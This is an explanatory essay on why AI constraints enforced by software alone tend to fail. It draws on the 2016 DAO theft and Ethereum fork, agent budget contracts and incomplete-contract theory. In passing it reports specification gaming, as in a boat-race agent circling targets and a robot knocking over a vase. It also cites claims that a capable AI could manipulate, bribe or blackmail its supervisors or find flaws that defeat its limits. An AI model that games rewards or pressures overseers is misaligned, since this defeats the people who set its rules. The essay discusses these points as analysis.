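# Why purely code-enforced constraints on AI systems tend to fail or be overridden

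## What it means for software alone to enforce a rule on an AI

A code-enforced constraint is a rule that a computer program applies by itself, either by making a forbidden act impossible or by blocking attempts at it. For example, a cash machine enforces a daily withdrawal limit. But the bank behind the machine can raise the limit, refund a mistake or answer to a court. A constraint is *purely* code-enforced when nobody relies on any such person or institution.

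Some researchers want software to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI), partly because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. AI models that act through software tools, such as by sending payments or running programs, are called AI agents. The closest thing to a practical test of the idea comes from blockchains, shared record-keeping systems whose users have entrusted large sums to self-executing programs. Since 2016, many blockchain communities have stopped, changed or reversed these programs when they produced results that people did not want.

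Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent may spend up to $10,000 a week, only with approved suppliers, and only on goods fit for their purpose. What would it take for software alone to enforce these rules?

### Three ways to make a rule bind

The company could threaten to shut the agent down and sue the firm that sold it if money goes missing. It could rely on the agent's own judgement by choosing a model that consistently tends to respect a budget. Or it could route every payment through a small program that adds up the week's spending, checks whether the supplier is on a list, and refuses any payment that breaks the rule.

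In *The Law of the Horse*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (1999) drew much the same distinctions for human beings. Law threatens punishment after the fact. Social norms work partly through a community's disapproval and partly because people internalize them beforehand. Markets constrain through price. Physical surroundings, which Lessig called architecture, constrain people at the moment they act, as a brick wall does, and software belongs in the same category. In an earlier talk, *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) said that code "is not optional" for ordinary users, but made an exception for hackers.

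Developers can get an AI model to internalize a rule by training it on examples of good answers and then adjusting it further towards outputs that people prefer. Both steps change the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the second step, preference-based training, as the anchor of present-day alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Training gives the model a disposition that carries over from task to task and can cover cases nobody wrote down. A well-trained purchasing agent, for example, might turn down a suspiciously cheap pallet of fire extinguishers even though no list forbids it. The disposition makes such behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

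The payment program runs outside the model and blocks spending above $10,000 regardless of how the training turned out, but it has no effect on anything the agent does by another route. Only this outer program is a code-enforced constraint in the sense used here.

### How a blockchain carries out a payment

Whoever runs a company's server controls the payment program on it. Blockchains are an attempt to do without that operator. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017), an article on contract law, gives a minimal example of a blockchain entry in which Murray pays Reuben 10 bitcoins on March 2 at 4 p.m.

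Murray signs the instruction with a private key, a secret number that proves authority over the account. The instruction goes to a network of computers that hold copies of the record and check that the signature is valid and that Murray has 10 coins to spend. Validators, who run the computers that decide which transactions the blockchain accepts, bundle the payment with others into a block and attach it to the earlier blocks. (On Bitcoin and early Ethereum, miners play this role.) If Murray later edits one copy to take the coins back, the other computers detect the mismatch and ignore that copy. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) point out in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* that people can rebuild the whole network from a single surviving copy, so a public blockchain is extremely hard for any one authority to shut down.

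Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also hold programs called smart contracts, which hold or move assets automatically when their conditions are met. Suppose Murray promises Reuben 10 coins in return for a digital token. Reuben has to trust Murray to pay. If Murray first locks the coins in a smart contract that releases them when the token arrives, Reuben can read the code instead of relying on Murray's word. *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), from the smart contract auditing firm ConsenSys Diligence, uses a similar example to argue that because the code cannot change, the person who made the promise cannot affect the outcome and the other side needs no trust.

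Developers can't repair code that cannot change, so they often split a contract in two. Users send their requests to a front contract that stays the same, and it passes them to a second contract that contains the rules. The ethereum.org guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that a developer changes the rules by pointing the front contract at a new second contract. The power to do this is called an upgrade key, and whoever holds one can rewrite Murray's promise after Reuben has relied on it. A contract that nobody has the power to change is called immutable.

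The operators of a blockchain's computers can also change its rules or records by agreeing to run different software. A hard fork is a change to those rules or records that every participant must adopt or reject. Suppose a new version of the software erases Murray's payment of 10 coins to Reuben. Participants who install it see the coins in Murray's account, while those who refuse it keep the old record, in which Reuben has them. If both groups persist, there are two chains. A rollback is less selective because participants discard the most recent blocks, which undoes every payment in them, not just Murray's. No single person can impose either change. De Filippi and colleagues accordingly describe a blockchain's rules as unchangeable without its users' agreement, which leaves open what happens when enough users do agree.

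### From the vending machine to "code is law"

The idea of a smart contract is older than the blockchain. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1997) proposed building contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive, sometimes prohibitively so. He describes the vending machine as the ancestor of the smart contract. It takes coins and hands over a drink, and its lock can be imperfect as long as breaking in costs more than the money in the till.

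Szabo then worked through the example of a car bought on credit. A first version of the program lets only the owner start the car, which stops thieves but also stops the lender from recovering the car if the owner quits paying. A second version therefore gives the lender access, and a third allows that access only after missed payments and ends it permanently with the last instalment. Even then, the program needs an exception so that it doesn't cut the engine of a car doing 75 on the freeway. Each refinement came from someone thinking of another case. Szabo observed that most contract disputes involve an event that nobody foresaw or specified, and kept a role for adjudicators in the design. Szabo called measures that make a breach impossible "proactive" and those that deter or compensate for one "reactive", and expected a shift towards proactive measures without reactive ones disappearing.

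Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that software already regulates behaviour because it determines how easy it is to protect privacy or censor speech. The 1998 talk had compared two university networks. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and go online anonymously, while Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace what they did. Both networks used the same basic internet protocols, and the difference was the administrators' choice. Lessig concluded from such cases that the public should have a say in how code regulates, since people write it and can rewrite it. He also warned against faith in "freedom guaranteed by the code". His argument does not imply that whatever a program permits is right.

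Some blockchain advocates later made the stronger claim that "code is law" means whatever a program permits is legitimate and should stand. Ethereum Classic is the blockchain that kept its original record when most of Ethereum reversed the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. Its statement of principles, *Code is Law*, makes a contract's code the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain, with no refunds unless someone programmed them in advance. It also anticipates "virtual jurisdictions" that would stand above national legal systems and sometimes replace them.

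Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, offered a milder reading from the same camp, comparing code to gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, and the person who pushed it still goes to jail if it kills a passer-by. On this view, transactions are final on the chain and courts deal with the thieves. Arvicco also had a good argument for finality. A community that reverses one theft must explain why it lets the others stand, and it has no body of law, due process or appeal with which to do so. That is a reason to distrust improvised exceptions, even if one thinks the code's result was unjust.

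### Two uses in AI

The first use of code is to limit what an AI does. In *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro proposes a software "harness" that checks every action a risky model proposes against safety rules before carrying it out. Omohundro prefers this to models that constrain themselves, an approach he considers only partially successful so far. He argues that people should write the rules in advance and let machines enforce them, because a human supervisor thinks too slowly and takes in too little to control a very capable system, and could be manipulated, bribed or blackmailed by it. Under what Omohundro calls provable contracts, the AI must supply a mathematical proof that its action obeys the rule, so nobody has to trust its intentions.

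Tomašev and colleagues consider a more commercial setting, a market in which AI agents hire one another. Their smart contracts would encode the payment for a task and its limits, such as a cap on computing resources or a ban on reading certain data. If a check failed, the contract would withhold the money and call in an overseer. Before starting a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

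The second use is to protect an AI from people. A developer might promise a model that it will preserve the model's weights, or set money aside for the model's purposes in exchange for honest work. An AI cannot sue a developer for breaking a promise, so it has even more reason than Reuben to want the payment locked in a program. But this program has to bind the company, which usually runs the machines, while the code that limits the purchasing agent binds the AI on the company's behalf.

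Blockchains also let both uses work across borders. If the purchasing agent works in one country and its supplier in another, a smart contract can settle the payment without the courts of either. De Filippi and colleagues recall that early internet advocates expected the same freedom from governments, but a few large companies came to control much of the network, and governments applied the law to those companies. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* recounts an older attempt to avoid the law by using a machine. The British bookseller Richard Carlile sold banned books through a clockwork dispenser so that no prosecutor could prove that a human had sold them, but the court convicted him and an employee anyway.

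Neither of the two AI proposals relies on code alone. Omohundro wants provable contracts tied into the legal system, and Tomašev and colleagues include smart contracts as one part of a four-layer defence because they think no single measure is likely to be enough. A purely code-enforced constraint on an AI needs what De Filippi and colleagues call rule *of* code, where the program applies to everyone and nobody stands above it. They distinguish this from rule *by* code, where an operator stands above the program and uses it as an instrument.

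### What pure enforcement requires

With nobody behind the program, four conditions have to hold together.

1. **The rule is right for every case.** A $10,000 cap stops the purchasing agent from wasting money. It also stops the agent from buying a $12,000 pump while the warehouse floods.
2. **The program matches the rule.** If the program counts calendar weeks, the agent can spend $10,000 just before midnight on Sunday and another $10,000 just after. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what the company meant by a week.
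3. **The program's inputs are true.** The program can add up payments that pass through it. It cannot observe whether a delivered ladder is safe to stand on, and depends for that on an oracle, which is whatever tells a program about facts it cannot observe itself.
4. **Nobody can change the program or the machines under it.** "Nobody" includes the holder of an upgrade key, a majority of validators and a technician with access to the server. It also includes the agent, which may be closer to Lessig's hacker than to the ordinary user: Omohundro cites a test in which AI agents found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of large software projects.

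The fourth condition can be met to different degrees. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* calls a smart contract strong if changing or revoking it would be prohibitively expensive, and weak otherwise. Szabo's vending machine only needs a lock that costs more to break than the till is worth. Modest security can likewise be enough for a constraint on a few thousand dollars of office supplies, but a constraint that guards something far more valuable faces attackers willing to spend far more.

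The fourth condition is also hard to reconcile with the other three. If the company discovers that its cap was too low, or that its program miscounts weeks, only someone with the power to change the program can fix the mistake. But if anyone has that power, the constraint is no longer purely code-enforced.

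## The DAO in 2016: from a flaw in the code to the reversal of the theft

In 2016, programmers at the German company Slock.it designed an investment fund that had no managers and whose rules were a smart contract on Ethereum. Enthusiasts called this arrangement a decentralized autonomous organization, and the fund kept its placeholder name, The DAO. Within three months of its launch, someone took almost a third of its money through a flaw in the code, and the people who ran Ethereum's computers took the money back.

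### A fund run by its code

For 28 days from April 30, 2016, anyone could buy tokens in The DAO by sending it ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders would then vote on which projects to fund, and those with more tokens would have more votes. According to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people sent almost 12 million ether. That was about 14% of all ether in existence and worth roughly $150 million, which made The DAO the largest crowdfunding campaign up to that time.

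The program that held this money was only about 900 lines long. Code can't verify that a company applying for funding exists, so a dozen curators, including Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, agreed to check applicants' identities. But neither the curators nor Slock.it could rewrite the contract or reverse a payment.

The fund told buyers on its website that the code on Ethereum contained all the terms. It described every explanation in words as merely educational and said that if an explanation and the code disagreed, "The DAO's code controls" (passage reprinted in Rodrigues, 2018, *Law and the Blockchain*).

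Christoph Jentzsch, Slock.it's chief technology officer, had worried in particular that someone with 51% of the tokens could propose to send all the money to themselves and win the vote. He therefore let any holder who disliked a proposal split from the fund and move their share of the ether into a new one, a "child DAO", before the fund sent any money. The thief used this split feature to attack the fund.

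### How one balance paid out many times

Suppose The DAO holds 1,000 ether and one holder's tokens entitle them to 10. When the holder asks to split, the program should lower their recorded balance to zero before moving the 10 ether. The DAO's program moved the ether before lowering the balance.

The order matters because an Ethereum account can be a program that runs whenever it receives a payment. During a split, The DAO also paid the holder any reward due, even if it was tiny or zero. An attacker could therefore use an account that responded to the reward payment by requesting another split before The DAO had finished processing the first.

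| Step | Left in The DAO | Moved to the child DAO | Attacker's recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks to split | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| The program moves 10 ether | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| The reward payment triggers a second request, and the program moves 10 more | 980 | 20 | 10 |
| The same thing happens 28 more times | 700 | 300 | 10 |
| The requests stop, and the program finally lowers the balance | 700 | 300 | 0 |

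Ethereum limits how many requests can nest inside one another, which capped the real attack at about 30 withdrawals per run. The attacker also got around the final step, in which the program lowered the balance, by moving the tokens to a second account just beforehand. The program then set an already empty balance to zero, and the attacker moved the tokens back and started again. In the example, a second run would take the child DAO to 600 ether.

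The purchasing agent's payment program could have the same flaw. If the program sends each payment before adding it to the week's total, an agent that submits requests quickly enough can spend several times its $10,000 weekly limit.

People knew about this type of flaw before the theft. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) points out that an earlier audit of Ethereum had described it. Peter Vessenes, a blockchain entrepreneur, warned on June 9 that many smart contracts probably had it. The developers of a smaller project confirmed that the attack worked and alerted The DAO's programmers. On June 12, Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that no funds were at risk. DuPont calls the statement technically true but adds that Tual later regretted it.

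Slock.it had a repair ready but could not install it until the token holders had reviewed the new version for two weeks and voted for it. Even then, a similar attack would still have worked, because the repair corrected the function that paid rewards but left the steps in the wrong order in the function that carried out splits. A company that discovered such a flaw in an ordinary payment system could have switched the system off while it looked for a better repair.

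### Fighting the theft with more code

On June 17, 2016, an unknown person used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, roughly 30% of the fund and then worth about $50 million, into a child DAO. Gerard's *The DAO* records that the price of ether fell from $21.50 to $15.

The thief couldn't spend the ether yet, because a new child DAO had to stay open to investors for about 27 days before anyone could begin to withdraw from it. The child DAO also ran the same code as its parent, so getting the ether out required another proposal and at least another week's wait. These waiting periods were part of the contract, and they gave people time to overrule it. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, told Bitcoin Magazine (2016) that the delay would let users, miners and developers decide what to do.

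People began responding to the theft within hours. Some flooded the network with transactions to slow the drain, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported. Leading Ethereum developers gathered in a private chat and asked the major exchanges, where people trade ether for ordinary money, to halt trading. According to DuPont, some exchanges resisted because they feared a panic, but they eventually gave in. The response depended on a few people who knew whom to contact, and it didn't involve the fund's voting procedures.

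A group of friendly hackers, the Robin Hood group, then used the same flaw to move The DAO's remaining ether into a child DAO of their own, so that the thief couldn't take it. But their child DAO had the flaw too, and the thief could attack it in turn, having bought into other people's splits. Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer estimated on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that without further intervention investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how this contest went.

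#### Why the soft fork failed

In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, published on the day of the theft, Buterin (2016) proposed freezing the money. Miners would install software that rejected any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. This was a soft fork, a change that makes the rules stricter and can work once most miners adopt it, even if other participants keep their old software. Buterin stressed that it would not reverse any transaction. If it worked, the thief's ether would stay frozen, and the ether rescued by the friendly hackers would be used to pay investors back about 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in.

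The soft fork had a flaw of its own, because it would have let attackers flood the network with useless work without paying for it. Everyone who runs a program on Ethereum pays a fee, known as gas, for the computing it uses. Normally the fee is due even if the program fails, which makes such flooding expensive. Under the soft fork, a miner would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, throw it away and collect nothing.

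An attacker could therefore send a program that performed a million pointless calculations and touched The DAO only at the end, and the miner would do all the work for free. The attacker could promise an enormous fee so that miners would choose that transaction first. Hess, Keefer and Sirer warned that Ethereum could end up with mostly empty blocks. The attack would cost almost nothing and could slow every other contract on the network, though it wouldn't release the stolen ether.

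Miners couldn't solve the problem by scanning programs in advance, because an attacker can disguise the address a program will contact, and no general method can work out what every program will do without running it. The trio published their warning on June 28, two days before the planned start of the freeze. The same day, Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high in *Security Alert*, an official notice on the Ethereum blog, and the developers dropped the plan.

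The soft fork was itself a code-enforced constraint with a simple rule, "nobody may withdraw from these accounts". Experts wrote it under intense public scrutiny, and it still contained a serious mistake. But they wrote it in a hurry, so the episode is better evidence about emergency repairs than about what careful programmers can achieve.

### The vote and the hard fork

That left a choice between accepting the loss and changing Ethereum's records. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on July 15 that no single body could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind the blockchain. The Foundation's developers would consult an informal online poll called carbonvote, in which people voted with the ether they held. The result would determine whether the Foundation's software adopted the fork by default. Users who wanted the other option would have to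 select it themselves.

By July 16, holders of about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence had voted, a turnout of 5.5%. Votes for the fork made up 87% of the ether voted, or less than 5% of all ether, and a quarter of that support came from a single address. Rodrigues reports that between 85% and 89% of ether holders supported the fork, but such a figure applies only to those who took part in the poll.

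The poll was also very short, and some of the fork's promoters had a stake in the result. Gerard notes that several leading figures at the Foundation were curators of The DAO, had invested heavily in it, or both. Saying that "the community decided" therefore overstates what happened, though none of this proves that most users opposed the fork. People who didn't vote may have been content with either outcome, or may never have heard about the poll.

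The fork took effect on July 20, 2016, at block 1,920,000. Ordinarily, ether leaves an account only when the account's owner signs an instruction or the program that controls the account sends it. At this block, the new software moved about 12 million ether without either, taking it from a list of accounts connected with The DAO, including the child DAOs of the thief and the friendly hackers, and putting it into a refund contract. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported the same day that about 85% of miners were working on the new chain and that investors had already recovered 4.5 million ether.

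The fork changed who held certain ether but left the existing blocks in place, including the ones that recorded the theft, so payments made after the theft still stood. Many accounts get this wrong. Fortune (2016) described a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions, and Rodrigues writes that the network erased the blockchain from the theft onward. A rollback would have canceled every payment made on Ethereum since June 17.

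The fork could be this precise because the ether was in known accounts. If the thief had been able to sell the stolen ether on the first day, it would have passed to buyers who knew nothing about the theft. The fork's supporters would then have had to take it from those buyers, create new ether and dilute everyone's holdings, or let the loss stand.

### The chain that kept the theft

Some miners refused the new software and continued the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained to users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who owned ether before July 20 now had the same amount on both chains. The thief had coins only on the old chain, where the theft had not been reversed. According to the title of a July 25 online discussion that Gerard cites, the attacker had withdrawn all of them.

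The dissenters set out their reasons in the Ethereum Classic declaration of independence. They conceded that rescuing the investors had "felt right" at first. But they argued that if a majority can move one person's ether, every balance depends on what the majority thinks of its owner, and units of ether are no longer interchangeable. They also asked who was entitled to judge right and wrong for people around the world with different laws and beliefs. They complained that the Foundation's developers had first called carbonvote unofficial and then relied on it.

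One of their grievances, a practical one, was that the two chains accepted the same signed instructions. If Murray paid Reuben 10 coins on the new chain, Reuben could copy the instruction to the old chain and collect 10 coins there too. The Foundation had released the fork without a safeguard against this. Ethereum Classic fixed the problem in January 2017.

People intervened even on Ethereum Classic, the chain that stood for non-intervention. In August 2016 the Robin Hood group sent 2.9 million Ethereum Classic coins to Poloniex, an exchange, and tried to convert them into ether. Poloniex froze 86% of them. It returned the coins about three weeks later, and the group set up a refund contract. The blockchain's rules had allowed the transfer, but Poloniex decided what the group could do with the coins once they arrived.

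Ethereum Classic survived but remained much smaller. On November 1, 2018, one of its coins traded at $8.96, compared with $196.56 for one ether. Its size also made it easier to attack. Miners use computing power to earn the right to add blocks, and anyone who controls more than half of that power can build an alternative version of recent history that the network will accept. An attacker can pay an exchange, withdraw something else in return, and then switch to a version in which the payment never happened. Attackers did this to Ethereum Classic in January 2019, fraudulently spending about $1.1 million, and again in August 2020, with estimated losses of more than $7 million.

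Myers points out in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that one of these attacks replaced more than a thousand blocks on Ethereum Classic, a chain founded on the permanence of its records. Its developers responded by hiring lawyers, though it's hard to say what the attackers did wrong by the chain's own standard, because the software accepts whichever chain has the most computing power behind it.

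Ethereum Classic's fortunes later improved. Its developers changed the mining method in November 2020, and when Ethereum gave up mining in 2022, Ethereum Classic became the largest smart contract platform that still used it. It was still running in November 2026. Its low price shows that most people who had to choose were willing to use a chain whose records had once changed by agreement, but it isn't evidence that Ethereum Classic's principles were wrong, since Ethereum also kept the Foundation's support, the original name and most of the developers.

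### Was it theft?

After the attack, someone published an open letter in the thief's name, but nobody has confirmed who wrote it. The Block's *New research claims to identify the man who hacked The DAO* describes a later investigation by the journalist Laura Shin and the analysis firm Chainalysis. The man they named denies involvement.

The letter's author claimed to have studied the code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with additional ether, and used it. The author then quoted the fund's terms, in which investors had agreed that the code prevailed over any description of it. On this view, the payout was valid because the code had made it, only the attacker had read the contract properly, and taking the ether back would be theft.

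DuPont read 73 online discussions, mostly from June and July 2016, and found sympathy for this argument even among people who stood to lose tokens. Others, more concerned about incentives than about the thief, argued that if the community rescued investors in a badly written contract, investors would have less reason to check the next one.

Rodrigues compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out without updating the customer's account. Few people would think the customer could keep the money. But unlike a bank, The DAO told investors on its website that the software was essentially their entire agreement.

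Those terms, however, were English sentences on a website, and the contract on the blockchain did not depend on them. Anyone who uses them to show what investors agreed to has already accepted that words outside the code can settle the question. Other text outside the code supports the opposite conclusion, since Jentzsch's design paper presented the split as a way for holders to leave with their own share. It's difficult to believe that thousands of people put in $150 million on the understanding that the first person to write a clever program could take everyone else's money.

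It is not clear whether the investors had a contract in the legal sense. Bramanathan (2016), in *Blockchains, Smart Contracts and the Law*, a post written for the exchange Coinbase a week after the theft, called it a myth that smart contracts are inherently legal contracts. If there was no legal agreement, the letter's appeal to the terms is much weaker. Courts have since faced similar defenses in other cases.

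Writing in Vice during the debate, the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi made the best case for intervention. Computer code covers only the cases its programmers foresaw. A judge can depart from the wording of a law when applying it literally would defeat its purpose, but no judge had that power over Ethereum. De Filippi argued that the people who ran the network therefore had to take on that responsibility themselves, and couldn't blame the code for the result because they were the ones running it.

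This argument works well against the thief, but less well against a bystander who had bought ether but no DAO tokens. The Ethereum project had advertised applications that run "exactly as programmed", without censorship or interference by third parties. The DAO's investors may have shared an intention about their fund, but this advertising had also given Ethereum's users reason to expect that nobody would move balances by agreement. The fork fulfilled the investors' intention by breaking that expectation. De Filippi thought people could rewrite their arrangements "as long as there is consensus", but a 5.5% turnout followed by a permanent split is weak evidence of consensus.

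The case that the thief took something the investors never meant to give away is much stronger than the case that the thief earned it. Whether Ethereum's users should have reversed the transfer is a harder question, because it also depends on who may decide, by what procedure, and whether they will treat the next victim the same way. Ethereum's users had not settled these questions in 2016. A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on the "surprising amount of debate" that agreement on such an issue required.

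### Did the fork prove that code is not law?

People often cite The DAO as proof that code is not law, but whether they are right depends on what they mean by "code is law." Myers distinguishes between the phrase as a description of how software constrains people, which is close to what Lessig meant, and as a rule about what people ought to accept. The fork is a counterexample to a strong version of the description, in which a contract's code always determines who ends up with the money.

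People who believe that the code's result should have stood can say that the majority was wrong to fork, so the fork can't refute their rule. Ethereum Classic's founders said this and kept a chain on which the result did stand. The same flawed contract led to a reversal on one chain and a completed theft on the other because people chose to run different software.

A single case also can't show how often people will override code. Conditions in 2016 were unusually favorable to an override. One fund held a seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened the whole network. The stolen money was stuck in known accounts for weeks. Ethereum was less than a year old at the time, and a small group of developers wrote the software that most miners used. A theft of $50,000, or one in which the money had moved on within minutes, might not have been reversed. Later forks and rollbacks on other blockchains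 are better evidence of how widespread such overrides are.

Defenders of smart contracts also reply that nobody edited The DAO's code. The contract ran as written, including the flaw. The reversal changed the layer beneath it, the software that keeps Ethereum's accounts. On this view, the case shows only that a blockchain's users can change the blockchain, which nobody had denied.

The first part of this reply is correct, and it helps locate the weakness. Protecting against bugs in the code does not protect against intervention by miners, or vice versa. Removing every bug from The DAO would not have made it any harder for miners to move its ether, and even the best-defended blockchain would have carried out the thief's instructions.

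But the reply concedes too much to defend purely code-enforced constraints. Investors cared about who would end up with the ether, not whether the contract's text stayed the same, and a change to the layer below could move the ether without altering the text. Myers adds that the lower layer is also code. If whatever code does is legitimate, then the fork was legitimate too, because it was new software that most of the network chose to run. The slogan makes both the theft and its reversal legitimate, so no one can use it to predict which to expect.

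## Choosing and writing the rule: what code can and cannot express

The DAO's program allowed something its designers never intended. But before anyone can check a program against a rule, somebody has to choose the rule and state it precisely enough for a computer to apply. Some rules stay almost unchanged when stated this precisely, but others lose most of their purpose.

### Rules made of numbers

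*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes tax software as the clearest success so far in turning law into programs. The software's inputs are mostly amounts, dates and reference codes, and the legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic. People still break tax law while using it, but mainly by entering false information, such as listing a holiday as a business trip, rather than by making the software miscalculate.

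The purchasing agent's budget is a rule of the same kind. But if the payment program counts by calendar week, the agent can still spend two weeks' budget within minutes around midnight on Sunday.

A rolling cap closes this gap. When the agent requests a payment of *p* dollars, the program adds up everything it has paid in the previous seven days, calls the total *S*, and allows the payment only if

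*S* + *p* ≤ 10,000.

No seven-day period can then contain more than $10,000 of payments. The program approved the last payment in any such period only after checking that it and all the earlier payments in the period totaled at most $10,000.

The new rule is stricter in one respect, because an agent that spends the full amount on Monday afternoon can't buy anything until the following Monday afternoon. The company must also decide whether a refund frees up room under the cap, and which exchange rate to use for a supplier that bills in euros. But these questions have definite answers once somebody thinks to ask them, and the program can apply those answers every time.

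### Budgets for AI agents

In late 2025, an engineering team set four AI agents to work together on research, and two of them got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the team received a bill for $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) starts from this incident and proposes that every agent work under a machine-readable contract. The contract lists the agent's inputs, required outputs, permitted tools, resource and time limits, success criteria, and the conditions that end the job.

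A developer can enforce the limits on consumption in two ways. The first is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left and hope that it economizes. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and cite earlier work in which models often overran tight budgets stated only in their instructions. The second is hard enforcement, in which a separate program measures consumption after each step and halts the agent when it reaches a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

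In their largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted every problem twice. Under a contract, the agents had at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for), and received running updates on how much they had used. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no updates.

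The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. It also made use far more predictable, reducing the standard deviation from about 72,700 tokens to about 3,200. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems under contract and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

Average consumption under contract was so far below 50,000 tokens that the token limit can rarely have taken effect. The limit of three rounds and the updates probably did the most to limit consumption, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It is good evidence that a combination of limits prevents runaway token use, but weaker evidence that hard enforcement alone does.

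A second experiment tested hard enforcement more directly. Three agents shared a token budget to research each of 50 topics, and the program that divided the budget never allocated more than the total. But in one run, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor gets a request's token count only after the model finishes answering, so it can block the next request but can't interrupt the current one. The purchasing agent's program doesn't have this problem, because it can check the size of a payment before sending it.

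Ye and Tan also gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits on time and reasoning. It solved 70% under the tightest limits and 86% under the loosest. On 24 urgent public-communication tasks, agents with iteration limits and an explicit quality threshold used 23% fewer tokens with no detectable drop in quality. One agent without them got stuck in an evaluation loop and never submitted anything.

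These limits worked because a program can count consumption. They capped the resources bad work could use and, in a few cases, kept an agent from getting stuck, but counting tokens can't show whether a research report is good.

### "Fit for purpose"

The purchasing agent must also buy only goods that are fit for their purpose. Suppose it needs a ladder. The company could program a test that requires a safety certificate, a load rating of 150 kilograms and a length of at least three meters. A ladder that passes could still be too short for a warehouse with shelves six meters up. The company could then add a rule about shelf height, and later discover that an electrician needs a ladder that doesn't conduct electricity.

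"Fit for purpose" refers to what the company needs the ladder for, which changes from one purchase to the next. Each repair to this rule therefore covers only one more case that somebody has thought of, whereas a single repair permanently closed the gap in the weekly cap.

More careful wording doesn't solve the problem either. In *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, Grimmelmann (2019) describes a US court case about a contract for 100,000 pounds of chicken. The buyer expected young birds suitable for broiling and frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court considered dictionaries, the negotiations, trade usage, government standards and market prices, found evidence on both sides, and ruled against the buyer, who had the burden of proof. The parties could have avoided this dispute by writing "young chicken suitable for broiling", but then they might have disagreed about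 what counts as suitable, such as whether the bird has to withstand 500 degrees or 550, and for how long.

Lawyers often choose vague words on purpose. "Reasonable" and "good faith" let a judge consider circumstances nobody knew about when the parties signed the contract, and Wiles argues that such words are hard to translate into code by design. "Harmful" is similarly hard to encode in a rule for AI. Wiles asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. The model found several ways around it. For example, harm might be physical or psychological, and preventing harm now might cause worse harm later. A programmer who wants to block harmful actions has to settle these questions in advance or replace "harmful" with something narrower, such as a list of banned chemicals.

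### Why no contract covers every case

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are incomplete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

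People leave such gaps partly because they can't foresee everything, and partly because writing down even the foreseeable cases takes time and money. Some facts are too expensive to verify. Parties can also leave a gap deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to renegotiate then or let a judge decide.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores every action in every situation. They write the formula with certain situations in mind, and it can give the wrong score in others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much as economists regard incomplete contracts.

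In one published example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room is empty during training. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in the robot's path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. The worker knows that courts and employers penalize breaking other people's things and that doing so is bad manners, and reads the contract as if it included those consequences.

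Adding "don't break vases" to the reward would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, nobody would care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems to draw on norms outside their reward functions, as the worker does.

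A code-enforced constraint is easier to specify than a reward function because it only has to define what an agent may not do. The spending cap gives a definite answer for every payment, but that answer can differ from what the company wants. The program blocks the $12,000 pump for the flooded warehouse and allows $10,000 of useless ladders. A human buyer under the same cap would call the boss about the pump, but a purely code-enforced constraint leaves nobody to ask for an exception.

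### Following the letter of a goal

An agent can also exploit gaps in a rule. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, without ever finishing the race.

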